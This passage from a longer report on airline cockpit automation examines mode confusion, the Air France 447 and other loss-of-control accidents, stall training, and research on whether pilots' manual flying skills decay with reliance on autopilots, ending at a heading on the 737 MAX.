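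The crew first set the flight management system to fly directly to the Cali beacon. In response, the computer removed the intermediate points from the displayed route, including Tulua, which the controller then asked them to report passing. They had trouble finding it. They then decided to head for Rozo, a beacon close to the runway. Their chart identified Rozo with the letter R.

But when a pilot typed R, the computer offered a list of beacons that did not include Rozo, which was stored under its full name. The first entry was Romeo, more than 100 miles away near Bogotá. A pilot selected it, and the autopilot turned the aircraft east towards the mountains while it continued to descend. The crew noticed the turn and steered back, but by then a ridge lay between them and the valley. When the terrain alarm sounded, they added full power and pulled up but did not retract the wing panels they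 had raised to descend faster. The aircraft hit the mountain, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

The Colombian investigators put most of the responsibility on the crew, who continued the approach after losing track of where they were and did not go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. They found that the computer's removal of intermediate points and the mismatch between the names in the computer and those on the charts also contributed.

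This was not strictly mode confusion, because the autopilot was following the right kind of instruction, but to the wrong place. As at Strasbourg, the computer treated a short entry as something other than what the pilot meant. In both cases a late change of plan had left the crew little time to check the entry, and both accidents were classified as controlled flight into terrain.

### How well pilots understood their automation

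Wiener, co-author of the 1980 paper on cockpit automation, spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines and published his results in 1989. The pilots generally liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about whether its automation reduced workload and errors. About 55% of survey respondents said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the aircraft. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how people work with automated systems, found similar results in a 1992 study of Boeing 737-300 pilots at another airline.

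Surveys depend on what people remember, and a pilot may be surprised without being in danger, so in a 1994 study Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight. The flight included events that tested what the pilots knew about the flight management system and whether they kept track of its modes. The pilots could operate the system in ordinary situations, but unusual and urgent ones exposed gaps in their understanding. The researchers chose events likely to reveal such gaps, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary flights.

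Sarter and Woods blamed the combination of powerful automation and poor feedback. A system that can change modes and fly long stretches of a route by itself needs fewer instructions from the pilot, so the pilot has fewer chances to notice what it is doing. If the only sign of a change is a new abbreviation on a display, a busy pilot can miss it. On this account, more training only partly helps, because a pilot who knows every mode still needs to know which one is active and what it will do next.

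Designers also had evidence in their favour. For the A320's certification, four crews flew 50 real flights and 20 simulator flights, using about a dozen scenarios designed to keep them busy. Observers recorded 97 errors and judged that one affected safety. According to the Commission of Investigation, the analysis found no error or misunderstanding in the use of flight modes attributable to unfamiliar features of the cockpit. Airline pilots then flew about 100 more flights without questioning the layout.

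But this was a weak test for rare mistakes. If crews confused two modes once in every thousand flights, there would be only about a 7% chance of seeing the mistake in 70 flights. An airline fleet quickly flies a thousand. The commission also could not determine with certainty from the surviving documents which modes the test crews had used, so it is unclear from those records how thoroughly anyone tried the combination suspected at Strasbourg.

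### The FAA's 1996 study

The Nagoya crash led the FAA to commission a wider study of how crews and automation work together. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) covered jets made by Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The study team came from the FAA, NASA and the European authorities, with advisers from three American universities. They read accident reports, confidential reports from pilots and published research, and met manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations. They thanked Wiener, among others, for contributions, so the report's agreement with the earlier research is not entirely independent confirmation.

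The team studied incidents, errors and training difficulties because accidents alone were too rare to reveal every weakness. It reported that the newest aircraft generally had a better safety record than the previous generation, and that modern cockpits had reduced or eliminated some kinds of crew error but introduced others. It did not estimate how many accidents of each kind automation had prevented or caused.

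Concern about mode awareness came up for every aircraft the team studied. Crews often described the automation doing things they did not expect, and asked what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. Pilots also differed over when to use the automation, particularly in an emergency. Some turned it on when its designers might have expected them to turn it off. The team also found weaknesses in crews' awareness of nearby terrain and of whether the aircraft had enough speed and height.

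The team traced these problems to the wider aviation system. Among human factors, certification rules focused mainly on workload and much less on whether a design encouraged mistakes. Designers did not always know enough about how people perform, pilots did not always know enough about the automation, and organisations did not share what they learned from incidents. The team warned that fixing one problem in isolation might make flying less safe.

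The report made 51 recommendations. It asked the FAA to:

- examine new cockpits for features likely to cause crew errors, and update the rules for autopilots and warnings
- review every airliner's autopilot for hazardous manoeuvres and subtle departures from the intended path
- require training on modes and on when to use more or less automation
- encourage manufacturers to standardise controls, mode names and data entry
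- collect information on incidents and errors as a measure of safety alongside accidents.

Some of the main changes to design rules took ten years or more. In 2006 the FAA rewrote its autopilot rule to require that designers minimise confusion about the system's behaviour and show changes of mode. The rule also requires that the autopilot not create a hazard when a pilot pushes against it, as happened at Nagoya. New rules for cockpit alerts followed in 2010. In 2013, 17 years after the report, the FAA added a general requirement that cockpit equipment help crews detect and manage their own errors. These rules mainly apply to new designs, so airlines could keep flying cockpits certified under the older rules and had to rely more on training and procedures to deal with those cockpits' weaknesses.

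## Loss of control after the autopilot disconnects

In the accidents of the 1990s, the automation kept working but did something the crew had not intended. When the automation stops instead, pilots may have to fly by hand without warning, in an aircraft that already has a fault and no longer responds quite as they are used to. Air France Flight 447 is the best-documented case. Its recorders preserved about 1,300 measurements and two hours of cockpit audio despite spending 23 months on the Atlantic floor.

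### Stalls and angle of attack

The *angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle becomes too steep. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon, which pilots see on their displays. An aircraft in level flight with its nose 3 degrees up has an angle of attack of roughly 3 degrees. If the nose is 15 degrees up while the aircraft sinks along a path 25 degrees below the horizon, the angle of attack is about 40 degrees and the wing is deeply stalled.

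Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, even though the aircraft is already losing height. Adding power helps much less at high altitude, where the engines have little extra thrust.

A slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift, and airliners cruise fairly close to the limit. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French authority that investigated Flight 447, puts the Airbus A330's angle of attack in cruise at Mach 0.8 only about 1.5 degrees below the point where the stall warning sounds. That margin corresponds to about 40 knots of airspeed. The A330 did not show pilots the angle of attack directly.

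### Why the autopilot disconnects

An airliner measures the pressure of the oncoming air with forward-facing tubes called *Pitot probes* and calculates its airspeed by comparing that pressure with the pressure of the still air around it. The A330 has three Pitot probes, each feeding its own speed calculation. The autopilot's computers compare the three results and discard any that differs too much from the other two. If fewer than two remain valid, the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnect because the computers have no reliable airspeed.

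This arrangement copes well with one bad probe, but much less well when something blocks several at once. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter the probes faster than the heaters melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the calculated speed. In one BEA example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show 97 knots. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

The computers that move the control surfaces run their own checks. They too reject speeds that disagree, and they also react if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. They then switch to another *control law*, the set of rules that turns movements of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the control surfaces. The main differences on the A330 are these:

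| Control law | Sidestick forward or back | Sidestick left or right | Defence against a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a change in flight path, felt as extra or reduced weight | Commands a rate of roll | Computers hold the angle of attack below the stall |
| Alternate 1 | As in normal law | As in normal law | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | As in normal law | Moves the roll controls directly | Warning only |
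| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | Moves the control surfaces directly | Warning only |

In normal law, a pilot can pull the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft. According to Airbus' figures, jets with this kind of protection have far fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than older jets. In alternate law, the same pull can stall the aircraft.

Alternate law also removes a physical cue that the aircraft is slowing. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull back harder to hold altitude as speed falls. An A330 in alternate law holds its path without that extra pull, so it can slow and eventually stall with nobody touching the stick. Certification authorities had accepted this handling because envelope protection would normally prevent a stall.

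### Air France Flight 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2:00 UTC the next morning, it was cruising at 35,000 feet toward a band of tropical storms. The captain went to rest at about 2:02, leaving two copilots in charge. The copilot flying, in the right seat, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring him from the left seat had 6,547. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced man his deputy. The pilot flying had worried aloud about the weather and wanted to climb above the cloud, but the captain had given no clear answer. At about 2:08 the copilots turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid storms on the radar, and slowed slightly.

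At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic throttle did too. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft began rolling to the right, and the pilot flying moved his stick left and back. A stall warning sounded briefly twice. The pilot then struggled to level the wings, moving the stick almost all the way from side to side, while the nose rose to 11 degrees. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which reduced its speed.

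At 2:10:16 the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds". He started reading out fault messages from the central display, including the change to alternate law. The messages listed what had stopped working, but none clearly indicated that the airspeeds disagreed. He noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose to a little above 6 degrees, which was not enough to stop the climb.

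The stall warning started again at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full power and pulled the nose up. Over the next minute the horizontal stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. By then, about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three displayed airspeeds were valid again and consistent.

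At 2:11:37 the pilot monitoring took control, but the other pilot took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned about five seconds later, as the aircraft passed 35,000 feet, falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Its nose was no more than 15 degrees up, but its angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. Neither copilot had mentioned the stall warning, which stopped within seconds of the captain's arrival.

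At 2:12:02 the pilot flying said he had no more displays, and the other pilot agreed that they had no valid indications. About 15 seconds later the pilot flying pushed the nose down, and the stall warning sounded again. At 2:13:32 he said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. Both pilots then moved their sticks at the same time. The ground proximity warning began at 2:14:17, and the recording ended 11 seconds later, with the nose still 16 degrees up. Everyone on board died, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

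### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The warning stopped because the computers were designed to silence it when all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots. The vanes that measure angle of attack need enough air flowing past them to give a reliable reading, so below that speed the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid. This was meant to prevent false alarms, but in a deep stall the measured speeds could drop that low. The warning sounded again when the pilot pushed the nose down and the readings became valid, and it could stop when he pulled back. On at least two occasions he responded to the returning warning by pulling back.

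The crew had already heard the stall warning for 54 seconds when it cut out, and for most of that time correct action had a better chance of working. The BEA thought that by the time the warning stopped, only a very determined crew that understood the stall could perhaps have recovered. This rule therefore probably did not cause the crash, and mainly hurt the captain's chances of working out what was happening.

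### What the recorders could not show

The recorders show what the pilots did with the controls, most of what they said, when the warnings sounded, and that the engines and control surfaces responded correctly. The evidence for ice is strong but indirect. The BEA calls ice the likely cause because the recorded speeds fell and recovered in a pattern that ice crystals were known to produce.

The pilots' reasons are much harder to establish. The BEA thinks the first pull on the stick is fairly easy to explain, because the pilot was startled, the false pressure readings made the aircraft seem about 300 feet too low, and he had no training in flying by hand at that altitude. The BEA found no equally good explanation for why he kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or still wanted to climb out of the cloud.

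He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He twice reduced power, tried to extend the speedbrakes and said he had the impression "we have speed". Stalls shake an aircraft, and some training material wrongly described shaking as a sign of excessive speed too. But he also applied full power when the stall warning started, which makes no sense as a response to excessive speed. The BEA concluded that he was probably reacting to two incompatible problems at once.

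Another possibility is that the pilot was following the *flight director*, green crossbars on each pilot's main display that show where to point the nose. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and reappeared automatically when enough readings agreed. The BEA had to calculate their position because the recorder did not store it, and found that they indicated a climb when they reappeared. Someone who trusted them would have pulled up and doubted the stall warning, but nobody can tell whether the pilot was following them.

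The cockpit was also noisy. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The BEA cites laboratory studies in which people with a heavy visual workload missed sounds, especially sounds that conflicted with what they saw. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. They may have missed it for this reason, or they may have heard it and thought it was false.

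The BEA studied reports of 17 similar events in which airspeed readings were lost, to judge how unusual this crew's response was. Crews rarely used the procedure written for the problem, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what they saw. Much of what went wrong on Flight 447 was therefore fairly common, except for the large and sustained climb. Earlier events had reassured the manufacturer, the airline and the regulators because none had taken an aircraft far from its path. They were relying on crews to use the procedure, but they concentrated on replacing the probes and missed that crews were not using it.

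### AirAsia Flight 8501

Another Airbus, an A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore, stalled after a change to alternate law on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people on board. A cracked solder joint had caused repeated faults in the unit that limits how far the rudder can move. The unit had failed 23 times in the previous year, according to DW, and The Jakarta Post (2015) lists four warnings between 6:01 and 6:15 during the last flight.

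The fault did not require anyone to take over from the autopilot, but after the fourth warning the crew tried to clear it by resetting a circuit breaker. AINonline (2015) reports that this interrupted the power supply, after which the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* reports that nobody moved the controls for nine seconds. The aircraft then climbed rapidly and entered a stall from which the crew did not recover.

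The captain, who was monitoring, had 20,537 flight hours, and the first officer, who was flying, had 2,247. According to AeroInside, the captain had watched a maintenance worker clear the same fault three days earlier by pulling circuit breakers and pushing them back in, but the aircraft was on the ground then, so nobody had to fly it while the computers were off.

The AirAsia crew had no airspeed failure to diagnose and had caused the disconnection themselves, but they lost control in much the same way as the crew of Flight 447. Both crews had been supervising a stable cruise, suddenly had to fly by hand without stall protection, and pulled the nose up. This suggests that Flight 447 was more than a problem with ice and probes.

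### Three accidents in which the speed drained away

Writers often cite three other accidents alongside these two as examples of pilots failing to take over from automation. In all three, the aircraft became dangerously slow before the crew understood what was happening, but only one involved an automatic disconnection.

Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 with its right autopilot engaged. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, was showing −8 feet. The automatic throttle used that reading, so it reduced thrust to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. Meanwhile, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the approach path, and the aircraft slowed.

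The crew had reasons to miss this. They had joined the final approach late and above the normal path, so they expected low power at first. They were also distracted when they tried to engage the second autopilot, as their airline trained them to do, and instead lost the one they had (AeroSafety World, 2010). They re-engaged it. The automation had been causing the problem for well over a minute, while appearing to fly a normal approach, when the control column shook to warn of a stall just below 500 feet. The crew added power only then, when they were too low to recover. Nine people died.

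Thirteen days earlier, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, had crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 49 people on board and one on the ground. The autopilot was holding altitude, and the aircraft had no automatic throttle. The crew lowered the landing gear with the engines at low power and did not notice the speed falling. When the stall warning shook the control column, the autopilot disconnected, as designed. A switch set for icing had triggered the warning early, so the aircraft was not yet close to a stall. The captain pulled back on the column instead of lowering the nose. The NTSB named his response as the probable cause.

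Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He switched the autopilot off and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the automatic throttle in a mode that did not control speed, though he believed it still would. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before the crew tried to abandon the landing. This was mode confusion, as in the accidents of the 1990s, and it happened in clear daylight with no mechanical fault in the aircraft.

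| Accident | How manual flight began | Fault or lost protection | Sudden handover in degraded conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Autopilot disconnected when airspeeds disagreed | Airspeed readings, stall protection | Yes |
| AirAsia 8501 | Autopilot disconnected after the crew reset a circuit breaker | Rudder limiter, stall protection | Yes, though the crew triggered it |
| Colgan 3407 | Autopilot disconnected at the stall warning | None, but speed was already low | Partly |
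| Turkish 1951 | Crew responded to the stall warning | One altimeter, and speed was already low | No |
| Asiana 214 | Pilot switched the autopilot off | None | No |

The distinction affects which remedy would help. Better training in manual recovery might have saved Flight 447, Flight 8501 and Flight 3407. On the Turkish and Asiana flights, a clearer or earlier low-speed alert would probably have done more, because the crews knew how to add power but did not realise in time that they needed to.

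### Experiments with surprised pilots

Researchers distinguish *startle*, a brief reflex triggered by something sudden such as a loud noise, from *surprise*, which occurs when events do not match a person's expectations. Surprise can last much longer because the person has to work out a new explanation. Accident investigators can rarely distinguish the two using a recording. The BEA included poor management of startle among its explanations for Flight 447, but it inferred this from the pilots' behaviour, so it could not test the explanation independently.

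In a simulator experiment published in 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this more directly with 18 airline pilots. Each pilot faced three emergencies that airlines regularly use in training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. They faced each emergency both in the familiar form used in training and when they were not expecting it. Nearly all the pilots responded correctly and in much the same way to the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected emergencies were less appropriate and varied greatly.

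Annemarie Landman and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2017 study. They had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps when the stall surprised them.

Both samples are small. Pilots in a simulator also know they are safe and that something is likely to go wrong, so surprise may affect them more in a real flight. The comparisons are still useful because the same pilots performed well when they knew what was coming. They had the skill but had more difficulty recognising when to use it.

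This matches the BEA's criticism of the training Flight 447's copilots had received. They had practised stalls in the simulator only at low altitude, where the margins are wider, and had known in advance that the warning would sound. A few months before the accident, all three pilots had also practised flying with unreliable airspeed, but the exercise produced none of the fault messages that filled the screen over the Atlantic. The BEA noted that no training programme could reproduce every way airspeed readings can fail, so crews also needed practice in handling surprise.

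### New probes and new training

On 27 April 2009, Air France began a programme to replace one type of Thales Pitot probe with a newer model. It modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. The older probes met standards stricter than certification required, but most reported failures had happened in conditions those standards did not cover. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed the problem before the accident and decided not to require replacement.

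After the accident, Air France finished fitting the newer Thales probes by 11 June. EASA then ordered airlines to change the probes again, and in August Air France fitted Goodrich probes in two of the three positions on each aircraft. It voluntarily replaced the third early the next year. A less vulnerable probe makes this kind of handover rarer, but it does not help a crew that loses its autopilot for another reason, as AirAsia's did.

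In the summer of 2009 Air France also gave its pilots an extra simulator session. It covered unreliable airspeed in cruise, high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall with the warning sounding. The BEA later asked EASA to require regular practice in manual flying near the stall, including at high altitude, and to bring surprise into training exercises. It also asked for changes to the aircraft:

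- a dedicated message when the computers detect that airspeeds disagree
- a visual stall warning to go with the sound
- a review of the rule that silenced the warning at very low speeds
- flight director bars that disappear, or point the right way, during a stall warning
- a study of whether pilots should be able to see the angle of attack.

The Colgan crash did more to change the rules in the United States. Congress ordered better stall training in 2010, and in 2013 the FAA issued a rule requiring airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in simulators. Most airlines had until 2019 to comply. European regulators phased in similar requirements from 2016. Stall practice is part of *upset recovery training*, which teaches pilots to recognise and correct dangerous pitch and bank angles and speeds. Earlier stall training had often rewarded pilots for losing as little height as possible,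 which encouraged them to add power and hold the nose up. The newer training teaches them to lower the nose first, even if the aircraft loses height. Airlines also needed better simulators, because many did not realistically reproduce how an aircraft behaves after it stalls.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the way pilots are trained affects how well they handle surprises. In a 2018 study, Landman and colleagues divided 20 pilots into two groups. One practised handling faults in varied and unpredictable scenarios, while the other could largely predict what was coming. The first group then did better in a new scenario that surprised both. The study shows a benefit in a simulator soon after training, but not how long it lasts or whether it would carry over to real danger.

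Accident rates cannot show whether the new rules worked. Airbus reports a fall in fatal loss-of-control accidents, but over a period that began well before the rules took effect and in which airlines were also replacing older jets with ones that have envelope protection. The AirAsia crash, more than two years after the BEA's final report, shows that publishing the lessons of Flight 447 had not been enough, but it happened too early to test the American and European training requirements.

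## Whether pilots lost flying skill

A crew may lose control after the autopilot disconnects because the pilots have lost flying skill through lack of practice, or because nobody taught them the manoeuvre. Bainbridge expected the first problem, called *skill decay*, in people who mainly monitor automated systems. The copilot flying Air France 447 had no training in flying by hand at cruising altitude, so skill decay can't explain why he lacked that skill.

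Even among pilots who once flew well by hand, different problems can look alike from outside:

- Their hand-flying has decayed. They read the instruments less efficiently or move the controls less smoothly.
- Their mental skills have decayed. They have trouble tracking their position, planning the next step or working out which instrument is wrong.
- Their skills are intact, but they have not followed what the aircraft has been doing, like the crew of Eastern 401.

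The remedies also differ. An hour of hand-flying does little for a pilot who can't navigate without a map display, and no amount of practice will help a pilot who is distracted by a light bulb.

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that the pilots' well-learned hand skills held up surprisingly well, but their mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly, but mostly with the autopilot on.

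### Recent practice and hand-flying

For years, the evidence on whether airline pilots were losing flying skill was mostly opinion. In a 1985 survey of pilots new to the Boeing 767, more than 80% strongly agreed that the new technology could erode manual skill, and 63% thought it had eroded their own. Ebbatson (2009) tried to measure the effect in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*. He and his colleagues published the main results in a journal in 2010.

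Ebbatson tested 66 volunteer pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. They flew in a crosswind with one engine shut down and without autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director. They followed a radio beam towards a runway hidden by cloud and then had to abandon the landing. Examiners rated 78% of the pilots as good and 22% as tolerable but weak. None had failed the licence check they had just taken.

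A pilot's total flying hours did not correlate with any measure of performance. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily. The correlation between recent approaches and variation in speed was −0.44 after allowing for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in this measure.

Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than a career spent in less automated aircraft. Twelve measures of performance were significantly related to recent practice and six to career experience, but the evidence for this comparison is weaker than these counts suggest. The printed significance values for recent practice fit only a more lenient, one-sided test. With a two-sided test for both, about five measures would have been significantly related to recent practice. The speed result for recent practice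 remains significant under the stricter test, however, while career experience was related to how pilots moved the controls but not to how accurately the aircraft flew.

All of Ebbatson's pilots flew the same type of aircraft, so differences between aircraft can't explain his result. However, pilots have some choice about when to switch the autopilot off, and those who fly well may do it more often. Skill could therefore lead to practice as well as result from it.

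Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, studied pilots whose practice depended much more on the routes they flew. A European airline selected 126 of its pilots at random, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
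|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers (A320) | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains (A320) | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers (A340) | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains (A340) | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet. The pilots then had to follow the radio beam by hand. Long-haul pilots strayed further from it than short-haul pilots. A pilot's fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, while rank and age had only minor effects. The A320 captains had more than three times the flying hours of the first officers, but about the same number of recent landings.

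In an earlier report from the same research programme, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' typical error was more than twice as large as the first officers'. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits of a licence test.

The long-haul pilots also flew a different aircraft, more than four times as heavy, which may have affected the results. The researchers respond that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike and that both must meet the same limits. That is reasonable, but no short-haul pilot flew the A340 simulator, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the aircraft.

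Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that precise hand-flying depends on recent practice, because each partly fills the other's main gap. Ebbatson's pilots all flew one type, and the long-haul pilots had few landings because of their routes, not because they disliked hand-flying. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying was below the standard for an airline transport licence, although low scores alone don't show that the pilots used to be better.

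### The thinking that manual flight needs

Casner and colleagues tested hand-flying and mental skills separately in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours. Only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management system.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, without the autopilot or flight director, they missed 7 of 48 speed targets and 5 of 48 altitude targets. With the autopilot on, they missed 4 speed targets and 1 altitude target. The difference was not statistically significant.

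When the pilots abandoned a landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while following the flight director with the automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 when they used neither. Some of their errors may therefore have come from combining manual control with partial automation, rather than from lost flying skill.

Pilots did worse on the mental tasks. Nearly all of them could tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven were off by two nautical miles or more when locating the point where they should abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without the automation had to keep a mental picture of the flight: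 "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would have warned of them.

| Hidden fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Who checked other instruments | Who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
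| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeeds were false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

The last fault resembles the one on Flight 447. Fourteen of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, a response the Flight 447 crew never sustained. Half of the pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, but the others had between 4 and 13. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better.

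This may be skill decay or inattention. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time when the flight management system was navigating and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose the mental skills it replaces. But the same correlations would appear if some pilots were just less attentive that day.

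No one had tested these 16 pilots when they navigated by radio beacon every day, so the study cannot show how much skill they had lost. The claim that their skills decayed rests on their recollection of thorough early training and on the 1971 experiment. Ebbatson and Haslbeck also compared different pilots, each at a single point in their career. Ebbatson proposed testing the same pilots repeatedly as they moved from older aircraft to highly automated ones, which would show any decline.

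### Encouraging practice without measuring it

Regulators issued non-binding advice before all of this evidence was available. In 2013, citing an increase in handling errors, the FAA issued a notice encouraging airlines to include manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. Later that year, a working group of government and industry experts recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise. EASA also published a similar bulletin that year.

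According to the summary in Gan and Gan (2026), *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no procedure for making sure that pilots kept up their hand-flying as well as their skill with the automation. The FAA was encouraging pilots to practise flying by hand, but it was poorly placed to find out how often they did.

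The same year, a committee advising the agency proposed in the FAA's *Recommendation 16-10* that each airline's policy identify suitable opportunities for manual flying and specify when pilots must use automation. The committee wanted pilots to expect to practise manual flying, but it set no minimum amount of practice. The FAA's 2022 advisory circular on managing the flight path covers manual flying and monitoring together, and it is also guidance rather than a rule.

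Encouraging manual flying may not achieve much by itself. Ebbatson describes two large European low-cost airlines with opposite policies, one favouring manual flying wherever possible and the other automation. Some pilots told him that switching the automation off gave them more work and meant they might stray outside the airline's limits, but that their skills would fade if they left it on. Monitoring flight data can discourage practice further if pilots expect someone to question every untidy approach.

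Practising manual flying on passenger flights also has risks. British investigators reported in 2002 on an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly the approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather, as the FAA would later encourage pilots to do. They had not selected the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. They noticed, switched the flight director off and continued, but the pilot could not stabilise the approach and let the speed fall too far. The tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. The investigators named inadequate manual flying skill as a significant factor.

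The FAA's notice also focused on hand flying, the skill that had held up better in Casner's tests. A pilot following a flight director by hand gets little practice in navigation or diagnosis. Casner and colleagues suggested practising those skills separately, perhaps on computer-based simulators.

US rules require an airline pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days, but don't specify how much of the rest of each flight the pilot must fly by hand. Haslbeck's long-haul pilots, who worked for a European airline, landed on average more than twice as often as the US rules require, yet flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. The US minimum is therefore probably too low to maintain hand-flying skill.

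US reactor operators have a much more demanding minimum. To keep an active licence, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, which is 56 or 60 hours. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. A shift at a normally running reactor gives little practice in handling emergencies, so operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year. Airline pilots have regular simulator checks too, so the two systems differ less than the minimum hours suggest.

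### From weaker flying to accidents

Poor flight handling is common in fatal accidents. Ebbatson cites a British Civil Aviation Authority review of fatal accidents to large public transport aircraft worldwide between 1997 and 2006, which listed flight handling as a cause in 29% and the primary cause in 14%. He warns that the review did not define flight handling exactly, so the figures may include mistakes made through the autopilot. They also include accidents in which pilots had never learned the right response, and they do not measure whether the pilots involved had practised less than others.

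Haslbeck and colleagues cite Air France 447, Colgan 3407 and Asiana 214 as cases in which too little recent practice and training had weakened pilots' manual skill. For Air France 447, the evidence points more clearly to missing training and surprise. The Asiana crew's main problem was losing track of what the automation was doing. The Colgan captain's pull on the controls could reflect skill decay, poor stall training or surprise. Even the A321 investigators found only that skill was inadequate, not that it had declined.

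In other cases, manual skill held up. In 2008 a flight control computer fault on an Airbus A330 pushed the nose down in cruise. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their handling. Counts of fatal accidents leave out recoveries like this, so they can make pilots' skills look worse than they are.

A direct test would compare accidents or serious incidents among pilots who had recently flown a lot by hand and pilots who had flown little by hand. This would be difficult because accidents are rare and the FAA could not say how often pilots flew by hand. The simulator studies measured errors such as drifting from a radio beam, most of which would not cause a crash. Skill decay has probably made some emergencies harder to survive, but the evidence linking it to accidents is weak, and nobody has shown how many it caused.

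## Faulty automation and the accident mix since 2016

The computers on Air France 447 detected bad airspeed data and handed control to the pilots. Computers can also keep acting on bad data, and the pilots then have to work out that a system they trust is flying the aircraft wrongly. This happened on Turkish Airlines 1951, where the automatic throttle relied on a faulty altimeter. The worst such accidents were the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which together killed 346 people.

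### Why the 737 MAX needed new software

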